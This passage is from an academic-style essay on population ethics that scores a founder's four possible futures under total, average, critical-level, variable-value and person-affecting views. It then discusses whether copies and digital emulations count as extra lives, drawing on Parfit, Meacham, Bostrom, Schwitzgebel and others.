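A level of 5 gives the same ranking as the total view, although it gives the crowd of 200,000 at 0.1 a very negative value, because each person subtracts 4.9. At a level of 11, the founder's thousand good lives count as a loss of 1,000 points. The gap between Descendants and Many Families is 384 in both columns, because the two futures have the same number of people.

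Greaves describes a dilemma about where to set the critical level. If it is low, something close to the Repugnant Conclusion returns. With a level of 5, the founder would do better by creating more than 50,000 people at welfare 5.1 than by creating a thousand at 10. Parfit (2016) thought this would be much less repugnant if lives at the critical level were reasonably good, as the philosopher John Broome supposes. But raising the level makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. With a level of 11, creating 80 people at welfare −1 lowers value by 960 points, less than the 1,000 points lost by creating a thousand people at 10.

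Parfit also describes a gentler version, in which a life between zero and the critical level has no intrinsic value, positive or negative. With a critical level of 11, the founder's descendants would be neither a gain nor a loss. This version avoids counting good lives as a loss, but it still assigns no intrinsic value to the lives of a thousand people who are glad to be alive.

### Letting the value of extra people shrink

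According to Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, many people think that population growth has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Sider reports that Hurka compares this to the effort we make to save the last members of an endangered species. Ng later discussed a similar view. On these variable-value views, the value of an outcome is its average welfare multiplied by a function *g*(*n*) of its population size. The function rises almost linearly at first, so these views rank small populations much as the total view does. It then flattens towards a ceiling, so they rank large populations much as the average view does.

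A simple function of this kind is *g*(*n*) = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* is the population at which *g* has risen halfway to its ceiling. Since average welfare times *n* is total welfare, the value of an outcome is then

total welfare / (*n* + *k*).

An outcome can be scored by what its average welfare would be if there were *k* extra people at welfare zero. With 10,000 past people averaging 11 and a *k* of 100, Monument scores 10.83 and Descendants 10.75. With a *k* of 10,000, Monument scores 5.50 and Descendants 5.71. Descendants scores higher once *k* passes about 1,040, so the ranking depends on a constant that nobody has a principled way to choose.

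Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, try to set the constant using a judgement they expect readers to share. The judgement is that, even if humanity has a vast future full of people much better off than anyone today, the world would not have been better without one happy present-day professor, if nobody else's life were any different. If that is right, the function has to flatten very slowly. With such an enormous population, a function that flattened quickly would already be near its ceiling, so adding the professor, whose welfare is below average, would make the world worse.

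The same happens in the running example if the past gets larger. With a million past people averaging 11, *k* has to exceed about 109,000 before the founder's thousand descendants count as an improvement on Monument. But if *k* is 109,000 and nobody else exists, 1.5 million people at welfare 0.1 are better than a hundred people at welfare 100. On the total view, just over 100,000 people at 0.1 would be enough, so the variable-value view reaches the same conclusion but requires more people. Spears and Stefánsson don't themselves hold that the Repugnant Conclusion must be avoided, but they argue that those who think so gain little by moving from the total view to a variable-value view.

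Diminishing value is especially hard to defend for suffering, because it implies that a second million miserable people would make the outcome only slightly worse. With *k* at 10,000 and everyone at welfare −1, a population of a million scores −0.990 and one of two million scores −0.995.

Some views in this family never count a good life as a loss. Sider's Geometrism ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, divides the second's by a constant *r* slightly above 1, the third's by *r*², and so on. Adding anyone with positive welfare raises the sum, but no number of people at 0.1 can raise it past a fixed limit. However, Geometrism strongly favours whoever is best off. With *r* at 1.1 and no past people, Monument scores about 140, Descendants 120 and Many Families 110, because the founder's 100 points count in full and most other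 people hardly count. A value of *r* nearer to 1 would weaken the effect, but Greaves shows that Geometrism always favours some transfers from the worse off to the better off. Sider proposed it only to show that such a view is possible.

### Why averaging turns into adding

The average view with a past at 5 ranks the four futures exactly as a critical level of 5 does, and the same holds at 11. Tarsney and Thomas proved that this is no accident. Call the people who will exist at the same welfare levels whatever the founder chooses the background population. If it has *N* members with average welfare *c*, then adding *n* people changes the overall average by

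(their total welfare − *c* × *n*) / (*N* + *n*).

The numerator is the critical-level score with *c* as the critical level. The denominator differs between options only because *n* does, and this difference hardly matters when *N* is much larger than *n*. So the ranking by averages approaches the ranking by critical-level scores. If the past average is 11, Monument lowers the average by 604/10,100, or about 0.06, and Descendants lowers it by 1,684/11,100, or about 0.15.

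The theorem also gives the size of background needed for a particular comparison. A critical-level view with the level set at 11 ranks Monument above Descendants, and the average view does the same once there are 460 past people with an average welfare of 11. With 768, the average view ranks all four futures in the critical-level order. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views approach the same critical-level view as the background grows, but they give no general figure for how large it must be. Several views that penalise inequality also turn into additive views that give extra weight to the worse off.

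The real background is far larger than 10,000. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and if other animals count, humans are a tiny minority. Tarsney and Thomas take a low estimate of 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time, suppose that a tenth of them die each year, and multiply by the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years raises the figure to 5 × 10²⁰. Even if animals are weighted by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, the total is still equivalent to about 10¹³ humans.

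Most of these animals had short lives and many died in infancy, so their average welfare was probably close to zero, and perhaps below it. If so, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with a level near zero, which is nearly the total view. A founder's descendants at 10 are then a large improvement on Monument, and so is the crowd. If the background average is exactly zero, 200,000 people at 0.1 are better than a thousand at 10 once the background population exceeds about 206,000. An averagist who adopted the view to escape the Repugnant Conclusion would have to accept something very like it when choosing whom to add to the actual world. An averagist who counts only humans may be able to avoid this, but needs to know how well people have lived throughout human history.

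The size of the background population greatly affects how much, on the average view, people should sacrifice for there to be a future at all, which is what separates Monument from the rest. Tarsney and Thomas consider a present generation of 10¹⁰ people at welfare 1 and a possible future of 10¹⁷ people at welfare 2, with an even chance that a catastrophe prevents that future. They calculate how much welfare each present person should give up for a small cut in that chance. For a cut of one in a hundred million, it is 0.00000002 points with no background population and 0.00004 with a background population of 10¹³ at welfare 0. With a background population of 10²⁰, it is 0.2, which is a fifth of the present generation's welfare and almost exactly what a critical level of zero implies.

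This dependence also leaves averagists open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in the Andromeda galaxy accept the total view and we in the Milky Way accept the average view. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare near zero and send us evidence of them, and we would then choose as if we wanted the largest total welfare. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a weighty objection, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way.

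The convergence requires the background population to be large compared with whatever the founder adds, but a founder with enough resources could create a line that far outnumbers it. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. With a line that large, the overall average would be almost exactly the line's own average, even counting every animal that ever lived on Earth. As defenders of averaging hoped, a line at 10 would then be better than a line at 0.1, however many more people the second contained. But a line a thousand times smaller with the same average would be just as good.

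Even that may not hold if there is life elsewhere. The universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part anyone from Earth could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond the founder's influence and belong to the background. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this than in their count of past animals. They also think the average welfare of such civilisations could be very high, very low or anything in between. On the average view, that welfare level would determine whether even 10⁵² happy descendants made the universe better or worse.

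## Whom would such a future be good or bad for?

On the total view, a thousand happy descendants make an outcome better even if nobody would have been worse off without them. People who hold person-affecting views reject this. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

This slogan is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose that adding a happy person leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, and that the founder could add the same descendant at welfare 10 or at welfare 12. The two results would then be equally good. But the second is better, because the descendant is better off and nobody else is affected. Broome used this kind of argument to show that neutrality can't mean equal goodness. Person-affecting theorists often respond by leaving some people's welfare out of the sum.

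### Whose welfare goes into the sum?

Presentists count only people who exist now. Necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever we choose. In the running example both groups consist of the original hundred, whose welfare adds up as follows:

- Monument: 100 + 99 × 4 = 496
- Descendants: 20 + 99 × 4 = 416
- Copies: 20 + 99 × 4 = 416
- Many Families: 8 + 99 × 8 = 800

Many Families ranks first because the 99 do better there. Descendants and Copies rank last because in both the founder gives up 80 points for people who don't count.

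Presentism has trouble when future people have a lot at stake. Suppose the founder can give the thousand descendants lives at 50 or lives at −50, and nobody alive now is affected. A presentist has to call the two outcomes equally good, which Greaves thinks is obviously absurd. A necessitarian can prefer the happy lives if the same thousand people will exist either way. But if the founder could also choose Monument and build shrines, the descendants would no longer exist in every option, so a necessitarian would ignore their welfare. On this view, the founder could then leave them at −50 for one extra point of personal comfort.

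Actualists count everyone who ever exists in the actual world, but not people who merely could have existed. Whose welfare they count therefore depends on what the founder does. If each future has different later people, an actualist who adds up welfare gets these totals:

| What the founder actually chooses | Monument | Descendants | Copies | Many Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monument | 496 | 416 | 416 | 800 |
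| Descendants | 496 | 10,416 | 416 | 800 |
| Copies | 496 | 416 | 12,416 | 800 |
| Many Families | 496 | 416 | 416 | 10,800 |

A founder who chooses Descendants, Copies or Many Families can truthfully say afterwards that it was the best option. Only a founder who chooses Monument has to admit that another option was better. This doesn't help a founder who is still deciding, and Greaves objects that whether one outcome is better than another shouldn't depend on which one happens.

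Other theorists refuse to compare outcomes that contain different people. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes a milder version from the philosopher Ralf Bader, who ranks populations of the same size by total welfare but refuses to rank populations of different sizes. On Bader's view, Copies is better than Many Families, which is better than Descendants, and Monument can't be compared with any of them. Greaves objects that some comparisons between different populations are obvious, for example when adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into hell.

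The far future could matter even to necessitarians, because people who already exist might still be alive in it. Necessitarians often conclude that it hardly matters, since almost everyone in it will owe their existence to choices we make now. If medicine could stop ageing, though, the founder could spend the resources for a thousand later lives on the original hundred people instead. If that gave each of them another 100 points on top of the 8 they have in Many Families, their total would be 10,800, and necessitarians would count all of it.

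Distant aliens might count too. Our influence can't reach another galaxy faster than light, so any aliens living there when it arrives will exist whatever we choose today. If those aliens live for thousands of years, the founder's descendants could eventually help or harm an enormous number of them. The descendants would then matter a great deal as a means, though a necessitarian still wouldn't count their own welfare.

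### Who has a complaint?

The children whom the other families would have had in Many Families never exist in the other three futures. On a person-affecting view, these children have no complaint, because nobody missed out on a life. The 99 do have a complaint, because each of them has 4 points fewer than in Many Families, not counting anything they lose by having no descendants.

It seems different if the new people are miserable. Many people think we have a reason not to create someone whose life would be worth avoiding, but no reason to create someone just because their life would be good. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. If the founder's thousand descendants each had welfare −1, someone who accepts the asymmetry would subtract 1,000 from the score for Descendants, giving −584. If they each had welfare 10, the score would stay at 416.

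A large population will probably include some miserable people. Suppose that ten of the thousand later people in Many Families have lives at −10. The score falls from 800 to 700, still well above Monument's. With 31 such lives, it falls to 490 and Monument ranks first, even if the other 969 are ecstatic.

Some critics conclude that the asymmetry would oblige us to stop having children and let humanity die out. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, replies that this example involves other concerns, such as a right to have children and the value of our species' survival. Meacham prefers a case in which a deity can add two people to a flourishing world, one extremely happy and the other with a life just barely worth avoiding, and no longer finds it counterintuitive that the deity should decline. It is harder to accept that 31 bad lives should rule out a future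 with 969 wonderful ones.

Defenders of the asymmetry can soften it. Thornley distinguishes soft, hard and very hard views:

- On soft views, creating happy people is never required, but it can be permissible even if it also creates some miserable people or harms people who exist anyway.
- On hard views, the happy lives can make up for new miserable lives but not for harm to people who exist anyway.
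- On very hard views, they can't make up for either.

If the only options are Monument and Descendants, the founder's loss of 80 points is the only harm to anyone who exists anyway. On a hard view, it would therefore be wrong for the founder to give up the shrines to have a thousand happy descendants. That seems mistaken if the founder wants to make the sacrifice. A defender could say that people may consent to harming themselves, but would then have to add something besides welfare to the theory.

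### Descendants who would otherwise not exist

Suppose the founder squanders half the resources before starting a family, so that the founder's descendants have welfare 3 instead of 10. Because the founder starts later and has children with different partners, they are different people from those who would have had welfare 10. Their lives are worth living, and they would never have existed without the squandering, so it's hard to say whom the founder has harmed.

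This is the non-identity problem. Parfit's best-known example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited until she was 21. We want to object that her decision is worse for her child, but the child she would have had at 21 would have been somebody else. Johansson (2018) explains in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases* that no one is harmed in such a case on a simple account, where harming people means making them worse off than they would have been.

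The nonidentity problem arises for energy and transport policies as well as for decisions about having children, because these policies change who meets whom and when they conceive, and therefore who exists a century later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that the problem affects a disturbingly large share of our choices about the future. In the founder's case, the later people in any of the futures can't complain that another future would have been better for them, as long as their lives are worth living. A presentist or necessitarian would even count the squandering as an improvement if the founder enjoyed it.

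### Are copies more life for the founder?

A founder might object that the copies aren't new people at all, and that their 12,000 points of welfare belong to the founder.

The best argument for this comes from Parfit's work on personal identity. Suppose surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a new body, and both resulting people have your memories, character and plans. If only one half had survived, most people would say that you had survived. If both survive, you can't be identical to both, because they are two different people. Yet your relation to each of them is just as good as it would have been if the other had died, so Parfit argued that this double success can't count as a failure.

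In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Parfit (1993) restated the argument by saying that one person can't be identical with two people, but can have what matters in survival with both at once. He held that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links.

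The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the view that identity is what matters in survival. According to Parfit, Lewis held that the case involves two people all along, who share a single stage before the operation. By the same reasoning, a founder who will have a thousand copies would already be a thousand people. But a plan to make copies does not seem to be a reason to give the founder more moral weight today.

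If each copy continues the founder's life in the way that matters, the founder's welfare in Copies is 20 + 12,000 = 12,020. Adding the 396 points of the other 99 gives a score of 12,416, which moves Copies from joint last to first. The total view gives the same score, because on this assumption everyone in the outcome either already exists or continues the life of someone who does.

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen use this idea to argue that the far future could matter enormously even on person-affecting views. Prudential longtermism is true of a person if our influence on how well things go for them depends mainly on the far future. In the strong version, the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the next hundred years.

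A treatment that stopped ageing would support the weaker version. If people's yearly risk of death stayed at 0.13%, the risk for an American aged about 30, they would live another 770 years on average. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that even an 8% chance of getting such a treatment puts most of a person's expected years of life more than a century away. Their threshold for the strong version is 10,000 times as many expected years after the next century as within it, which would require a yearly risk of death of one in a million or less.

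Gustafsson and Kosonen also consider uploading, in which a computer simulates a scanned brain. A simulation might run for a very long time, but it would gradually forget the person it came from. Suppose its connection to that person is multiplied by 0.9 every year. Even an endless simulation would then be worth only nine years of life at full strength to the original person, because 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9. A large number of copies could make up for this fading, and they could make further copies of themselves. This is Gustafsson and Kosonen's main route to the strong version. They claim only that a small chance of so much extra life could dominate a person's prospects, not that the technology is likely to work.

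The founder's 12,020 points depend on adding up welfare across copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen compare this with an average view, on which having several copies is like having an equal chance of becoming each one. On that view, the founder's prospect is worth 20 + 12 = 32 points, however many copies there are. Copies then scores 428, below both Monument and Many Families.

Their argument for adding up the value of the copies' lives starts with one copy that lives for four good years. Creating a second copy that lives for one good year doesn't seem to make things worse for the founder. If both copies instead live for three good years, the founder loses one year through the first copy and gains two through the second. So two copies with three years each are better for the founder than one copy with four. They also point out that the average view leads to a one-person version of the Sadistic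 Conclusion, in which creating one copy with a bad life can be better for a person than creating two with mildly good lives.

If we do add across copies, a weak connection is enough for Copies to beat Many Families. Each copy's welfare only has to count for more than 3.2% of what it would count for in the founder's own life, because the two futures' scores differ by 384 points, which is 3.2% of 12,000.

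### Reasons to doubt that the founder survives

A copy grown from the founder's genes would start as a baby with none of the founder's memories. On Parfit's view, that baby doesn't continue the founder's life any more than an ordinary child does. To continue it, the copies would have to start with the founder's psychology, and the best life to copy might not start that way.

The timing of the scan matters too. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a machine scans Parfit on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original with a damaged heart and a few days to live. Parfit thought dying in this situation would be about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica would take over so soon. He agreed that the replica's survival would be much less consoling if it had already lived its own life for forty years.

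Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, doubts that even the short overlap is good enough. After the scan, the original can't pass on new memories or intentions to the replica. The two are very similar, but neither can remember the other's later experiences as their own, and Velleman thinks this causal link is what matters. Gustafsson and Kosonen also find it plausible that copies made from an old scan don't continue the post-scan original. So just before being scanned at 30, a founder could look forward to a thousand further lives, but at 80 could look forward to none of them. Copies would score 12,416 from the younger founder's point of view and 416 from the older one's, which is awkward for a theory that gives each person a single lifetime score.

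Some philosophers still think identity is what matters, and that you survive only if exactly one later person continues your life. On that view, the founder might survive as one copy but not as a thousand. Others think that you need to keep enough of the same brain, or that your stream of consciousness has to continue without a break, and a scan sent to a computer preserves neither.

Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest a way of copying a person that might preserve the stream of consciousness. Surgeons could divide a brain, complete each half with a replica of the missing half, and repeat the process. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 people, each with on average about a thousandth of the founder's original brain. This method could satisfy someone who cares about the stream of consciousness, but probably not someone who cares about the brain itself.

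Thornley argues that dividing people is a problem for person-affecting views whatever we say about survival. Suppose Anna can either live a life with 80 points of welfare, or have 70 points before splitting into two people who each get another 100. If the two new people count as extra, hard views require Anna not to split. But Parfit's argument suggests that splitting is better for her, and it is also good for the two new people.

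If the copies don't count as extra people, person-affecting views face the same problems as the total view. The founder could make 200,000 copies at welfare 0.1 instead of a thousand at 12, and gain 20,000 instead of 12,000. Making one more copy at 12 would also count for as much as raising three of the 99 from 4 to 8. A defender can reply that the copies at least benefit someone who already exists. Thornley doesn't find this much more comforting, and neither would the 99, who lose the resources either way.

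### Letting later people stand in for one another

Meacham tries to solve the non-identity problem without giving up the person-affecting approach. On his theory, people are harmed if their welfare is lower than it would be in another available option, and the size of the harm is the difference. Welfare counts as zero in options where the person doesn't exist. We add up the harms to everyone who exists in each option, and only the options with the least total harm are permissible.

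Meacham then lets different people stand in for one another as counterparts. Four rules determine who pairs with whom when we compare one option with another:

1. Nobody has more than one counterpart in the other option, and no two people share one.
2. People who already exist pair with themselves.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. If several pairings are still possible, we use one that makes the harm as small as possible.

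The 14-year-old's child now has a counterpart, the child she would have had at 21, so having the worse-off child does harm. The founder who squanders half the resources harms each of the thousand descendants by 7 points. On this theory, creating the founder's crowd also does harm. If the founder could have had a thousand descendants at 10 points each but instead creates 200,000 people at 0.1, a thousand of those people have better-off counterparts. Each of the thousand is harmed by 9.9 points, for a total of 9,900.

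If the copies are new people, the four futures involve the following amounts of harm. The other rows show the amounts when one of the futures isn't available.

| Available options | Monument | Descendants | Copies | Many Families | Required choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 396 | 2,476 | 476 | 2,092 | Monument |
| All except Copies | 396 | 476 | – | 92 | Many Families |
| All except Monument | – | 2,396 | 396 | 2,012 | Copies |

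In the first row, Monument harms each of the 99 by 4 points and nobody else. Many Families harms the founder by 92 points and each of the thousand later people by 2, because each later person has a counterpart with welfare 12 in Copies. If the founder can't make copies, the later people's 2,000 points of harm disappear and Many Families becomes the required choice.

So the possibility of making copies can oblige the founder to build shrines, even though making the copies would be wrong. This can still hold when the advantage of copying is much smaller. If the copies had welfare 10.31 instead of 12, Many Families would involve 402 points of harm, and Monument would still be required.

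The options form a circle when compared two at a time. Many Families is required over Monument, Monument over Copies, and Copies over Many Families.

Meacham accepts that other options can affect what we should choose, and argues that this is a strength of the theory. The earlier argument starts with a thousand people at 10, adds a thousand at 4, and then brings everyone to 7.1. On Meacham's theory, we may add the extra people, and we must then bring everyone to 7.1, yet we should choose the original thousand over the two thousand at 7.1. Many people share these three judgments, and Meacham shows that we can keep them all only if the choice between two options sometimes depends on whether a third is available.

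That is a good reason to let other options matter in some cases, but it doesn't make the verdict on the founder convincing. The children in Many Families have good lives, but Meacham's theory counts those lives against the founder because a copy of the founder, who might have nothing in common with any of the children, could have had a slightly better life.

Meacham discusses a similar case, in which we can create nobody, two people at welfare levels 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9. Creating either pair involves one point of harm, so we have to create nobody. Meacham thinks this seems strange only because we would be permitted to create either pair if the only alternative were creating nobody. Greaves worries more generally that it is implausible that we should avoid creating someone with a very good life just because that life could have been even better.

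The verdict changes again if the copies continue the founder's life. The founder then has 12,020 points in Copies, and every other option involves more than 12,000 points of harm. Copies involves only the 396 points of harm to the 99, so it becomes the required choice.

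## Do a thousand identical copies count as a thousand lives?

The 12,000 points of welfare in Copies may belong to a thousand new people or to the founder, but either way we get that figure only by assuming that a thousand identical copies have a thousand lives' worth of experience between them. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether identical brains produce more experience than one brain does. Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom and are in the same conscious state. On the view Bostrom calls duplication, there are two experiences, which feel the same. On the view he calls unification, there is only one experience, which both brains produce.

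Under duplication, Copies keeps its total of 12,416. Under unification, the thousand lives count as one, so the total falls to 416 + 12 = 428. Copies then comes last, below Monument at 496, because the founder gives up 80 points to gain 12. The copies would have to count as at least 7 lives to beat Monument, 834 to beat Descendants and 866 to beat Many Families.

The figure of 428 comes from adding up experiences rather than people. Bostrom leaves personal identity aside and allows that two people could literally share one experience. Someone who adds up welfare person by person could therefore accept unification and still count the shared 12 points a thousand times. But if the whole group has only one life's worth of happiness, it is hard to see what the other 999 people add.

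### Why Bostrom accepts duplication

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. Unification implies that the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist who accepts it has no objection to making the copy. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because a brain in the same state happens to exist elsewhere.

We can apply this to the founder by giving each copy a welfare of −12. The total is then −11,584 on duplication and 404 on unification. Anyone who thinks that repeating a happy life a thousand times adds no value should check whether they also think that repeating a miserable one makes things no worse.

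Bostrom also argues that if the universe is infinite and full of random processes, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist anyway. None of the founder's four futures would add anything, so unification would no longer count against Copies in particular. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can still affect which experiences exist.

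Bruno Marchal called this argument "wishful thinking" in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a 2008 mailing-list post. He answered that all experiences may occur, but that some histories are rarer than others, and that this is enough to preserve ethics. However, if it matters how rare a painful history is, then Marchal is using rarity much as Bostrom uses the count of experiences.

An infinite universe is a problem for duplication too. If every copy counts, the universe's total welfare is already infinite or undefined, and adding 12,000 points doesn't change it. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) concludes that we shouldn't judge actions by their total effects over the lifetime of the cosmos. But if duplication is right, the founder has still caused more experience in this part of the universe.

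A further argument against unification is that it would weaken our reasons for trusting measurements. Astronomers measure the background radiation of space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 by mistake, but we can still trust our reading because many more observers get the right number. On unification, though, each exact experience exists only once, no matter how many brains have it. Bostrom presumes that there are as many possible experiences of seeing 3.1 as of seeing 2.7. If so, mistaken readings would be as common as correct ones, and we would lose that reason to trust ours.

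Finally, Bostrom thinks unification is odd in itself. It implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has already occurred elsewhere. This objection seems a little unfair, since a defender of unification can say that both brains produce the shared experience. The arguments about pain and an infinite universe are harder to answer.

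### Swapping brains and splitting computers

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), Zuboff imagines your brain and an exact duplicate at opposite ends of an operating table, with a scientist feeding both the same signals. The scientist swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, and you don't seem to have moved. You still don't seem to have moved as the scientist swaps the remaining quarters one by one. But if the scientist had picked up the two whole brains and swapped them, we would say that you had moved.

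Zuboff doubts that this difference in history could matter so much, and concludes that there was one subject with one experience in both places all along. Similarly, two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are still one novel with one Huck.

Bostrom replies that there is an experience at each end of the table at every moment, whichever brain we say has moved. He seems to me to be right about the number of experiences. If two identical ashtrays swapped pieces until all their material had changed places, there would be two ashtrays throughout.

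Zuboff goes much further than unification. If one brain then feels a jab in the back while the other hears a welcome voice, he holds that the same subject has both experiences. He also holds that all conscious beings are one person.

Duplication has its own puzzle, which Bostrom illustrates with a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through every wire, switch and memory cell, slide a thin insulator into it, and pull the halves apart. This leaves two complete computers running the same program. Duplication implies that there was one experience at the start and there are two at the end. Bostrom thinks the second one appears when the insulator goes in. Before that, if one half of a wire had been blocked, the current would have flowed through the other half, so the two halves still worked as a single computer.

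A founder could therefore double the copies' 12,000 points by slicing each copy's computer in two. This would raise the total for Copies to 24,416 without any of the copies noticing. That is hard to believe, but perhaps no harder than the claim that a thousand separately built computers have only one experience between them.

The insulator could also be leaky, or the parts so unreliable that the computer runs the program correctly only by luck. Bostrom sees no sharp point in such cases at which an experience would appear or vanish, so he concludes that there can be a fractional number of experiences, such as 0.85. This can happen with a single unreliable computer, so it is a problem for unification too. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, likewise argue that the number of subjects needn't be a definite whole number.

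In the sliced computer case, it is hard to tell one computer from several, and Kent thinks this makes it easier to believe that replicas share a single set of experiences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) includes the case among challenges to the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. If that view is false, digital copies might have no experiences to count.

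### What is a repeated experience worth?

Even if the copies have a thousand separate experiences, the total of 12,416 is correct only if each one is worth as much as it would be alone. Kent distinguishes two views that deny this. According to replication futility, running the same life many times is no better than running it once. According to replication inferiority, it may be better than running it once but is worse than running the same number of different lives.

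Someone could accept replication futility because they accept unification, or they could accept duplication and think that the repeats are worthless. If unification is true, there is only one experience to add to the sum, so replication futility is compatible with both the total view and anonymity. If duplication is true, there are a thousand lives at welfare 12, just as there would be if the people were all different, so anyone who values the copies less has to give up anonymity.

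Schwitzgebel imagines a cosmos that runs from beginning to end and then does exactly the same thing again. If the first run has value *x*, there are four simple views about the value of both runs together:

- Equal Value: they are worth *x*, so the repeat adds nothing.
- Linear Value: they are worth 2*x*.
- Diminishing Returns: they are worth more than *x* but less than 2*x*.
- Loss of Value: they are worth less than *x*, because repetition spoils something.

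The ranking of Copies is very sensitive to diminishing returns. If each copy is worth 99.9% as much as the one before, the thousand copies are worth about 632 lives and the total is about 8,000, well below Descendants. Copies stays ahead of Descendants only if each copy loses less than about 0.04% of the previous copy's value.

Rarity does make some things more valuable. If there were a billion *Mona Lisas*, none would be worth much. Schwitzgebel suspects this may only reflect our habit of valuing things by what we would pay for them when they are scarce.

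Schwitzgebel argues against Equal Value and Loss of Value with the example of a happy goldfish that has a thirty-second memory and swims round a ring-shaped pool. Each lap takes two minutes and is exactly like the last, but everything is new to the goldfish. If we stopped it and explained this, it would still want to go round again, and we would harm it by refusing, however many laps it had already swum. Schwitzgebel concludes that repetition adds value, though he allows that the first lap might be special. If the value added by each lap doesn't shrink towards zero, endless repetition is infinitely good.

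This is a good argument against shutting down a copy that is already enjoying its life. It is a weaker argument for making one, because a copy that has never existed cannot want to continue, as the goldfish wants its next lap. Kent's intuition about a similar case also counts against making copies. Kent would be happy to be promised an extra year of life as an emulation (a computer simulation of a person's brain), but would feel at best muted gratitude on hearing that other emulations would repeat the same year exactly.

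Some of the resistance to copies may come from a concern about fairness. Kent notes that it seems unjust to give one person many lives when we could give many people one life each. That is a reason to object to a founder who repeats their own life while other families get nothing, but it doesn't show that the repeated lives are worth less.

### One copy for certain, or a gamble on a hundred

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, tests these views with a choice. You learn that you and everyone else live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running on separate computers. They don't communicate, but they stay perfectly synchronised. The organisation that runs them has almost no money left and lets you decide what to do:

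- It can keep one copy running and shut down the other 99.
- It can bet the remaining money at 99 to 1. There is a 1% chance of winning enough to keep all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

In both cases, the expected number of surviving copies is one, and any particular copy has a 1% chance of surviving if the organisation picks the survivor at random. Dai would still keep one for certain, and guesses that most people would do the same, because losing some of the copies doesn't seem to matter much as long as one continues.

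The table below shows what Schwitzgebel's four views imply for Dai's choice and for the founder, taking duplication as given. For diminishing returns, each copy is assumed to be worth 99% as much as the one before.

| View | Total for Copies | Choice in Dai's case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Value | 12,416 | Either |
| Diminishing Returns | About 1,616 | Keep one |
| Equal Value | 428 | Keep one |
| Loss of Value | Below 428 | Keep one |

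Unification gives the same results as Equal Value. So a preference for keeping one copy is evidence against Linear Value, but it doesn't show whether the copies share an experience or add less and less value.

Preferring to save one copy for certain might not be evidence against Linear Value. One commenter on Dai's post would do so out of dislike for risk. Another replied that people avoid gambling with money because each extra dollar matters less to them, so the first commenter was already assuming that extra copies matter less. But people can also dislike risk for its own sake. We could check by replacing the 100 copies with 100 different people. Anyone who would still rather save one person for certain is reacting to the gamble, not to the sameness of the copies.

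Another commenter preferred the gamble because keeping one copy dooms the other 99 for certain, whereas in the gamble they all share the same fate. This reason makes sense only if the copies are separate beings who can be treated unfairly.

One commenter imagined that somebody else will certainly keep another 50 copies running, and thought this made indifference between Dai's two options look more reasonable. But unification also implies that shutting down all 100 copies and spending the money on a good time wouldn't be wrong, because the same experiences would continue elsewhere. The commenter thought we should reject our reasoning if it made us indifferent to that as well.

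Dai similarly worries that if other copies make our deaths matter less, then copies in other quantum branches or possible worlds might too. Most people care more about dying than that would imply, and Dai knows of no theory that explains why nearby copies should make a difference when copies in other branches or worlds don't.

### How different do copies have to be?

On unification, a tiny difference between the copies can greatly change the total. If the founder gave each copy a bedroom wall of a slightly different shade, the copies would have different experiences whenever they noticed the wall. If the colour affected every moment of their lives, however faintly, the total would rise from 428 to 12,416. In *Re: Subjective counterfactuals*, a mailing-list post written before the 2006 paper, Bostrom called it strange that removing a very slight difference between two programs could make it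 unclear whether there are two subjects.

In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2026) describes trying to use unification to explain the value of variety. He decided not to rely on it because it implies that the best future would be a huge number of lives with only trivial differences, which is hardly more varied than exact repetition. He also thinks two blissful clones are much better than one.

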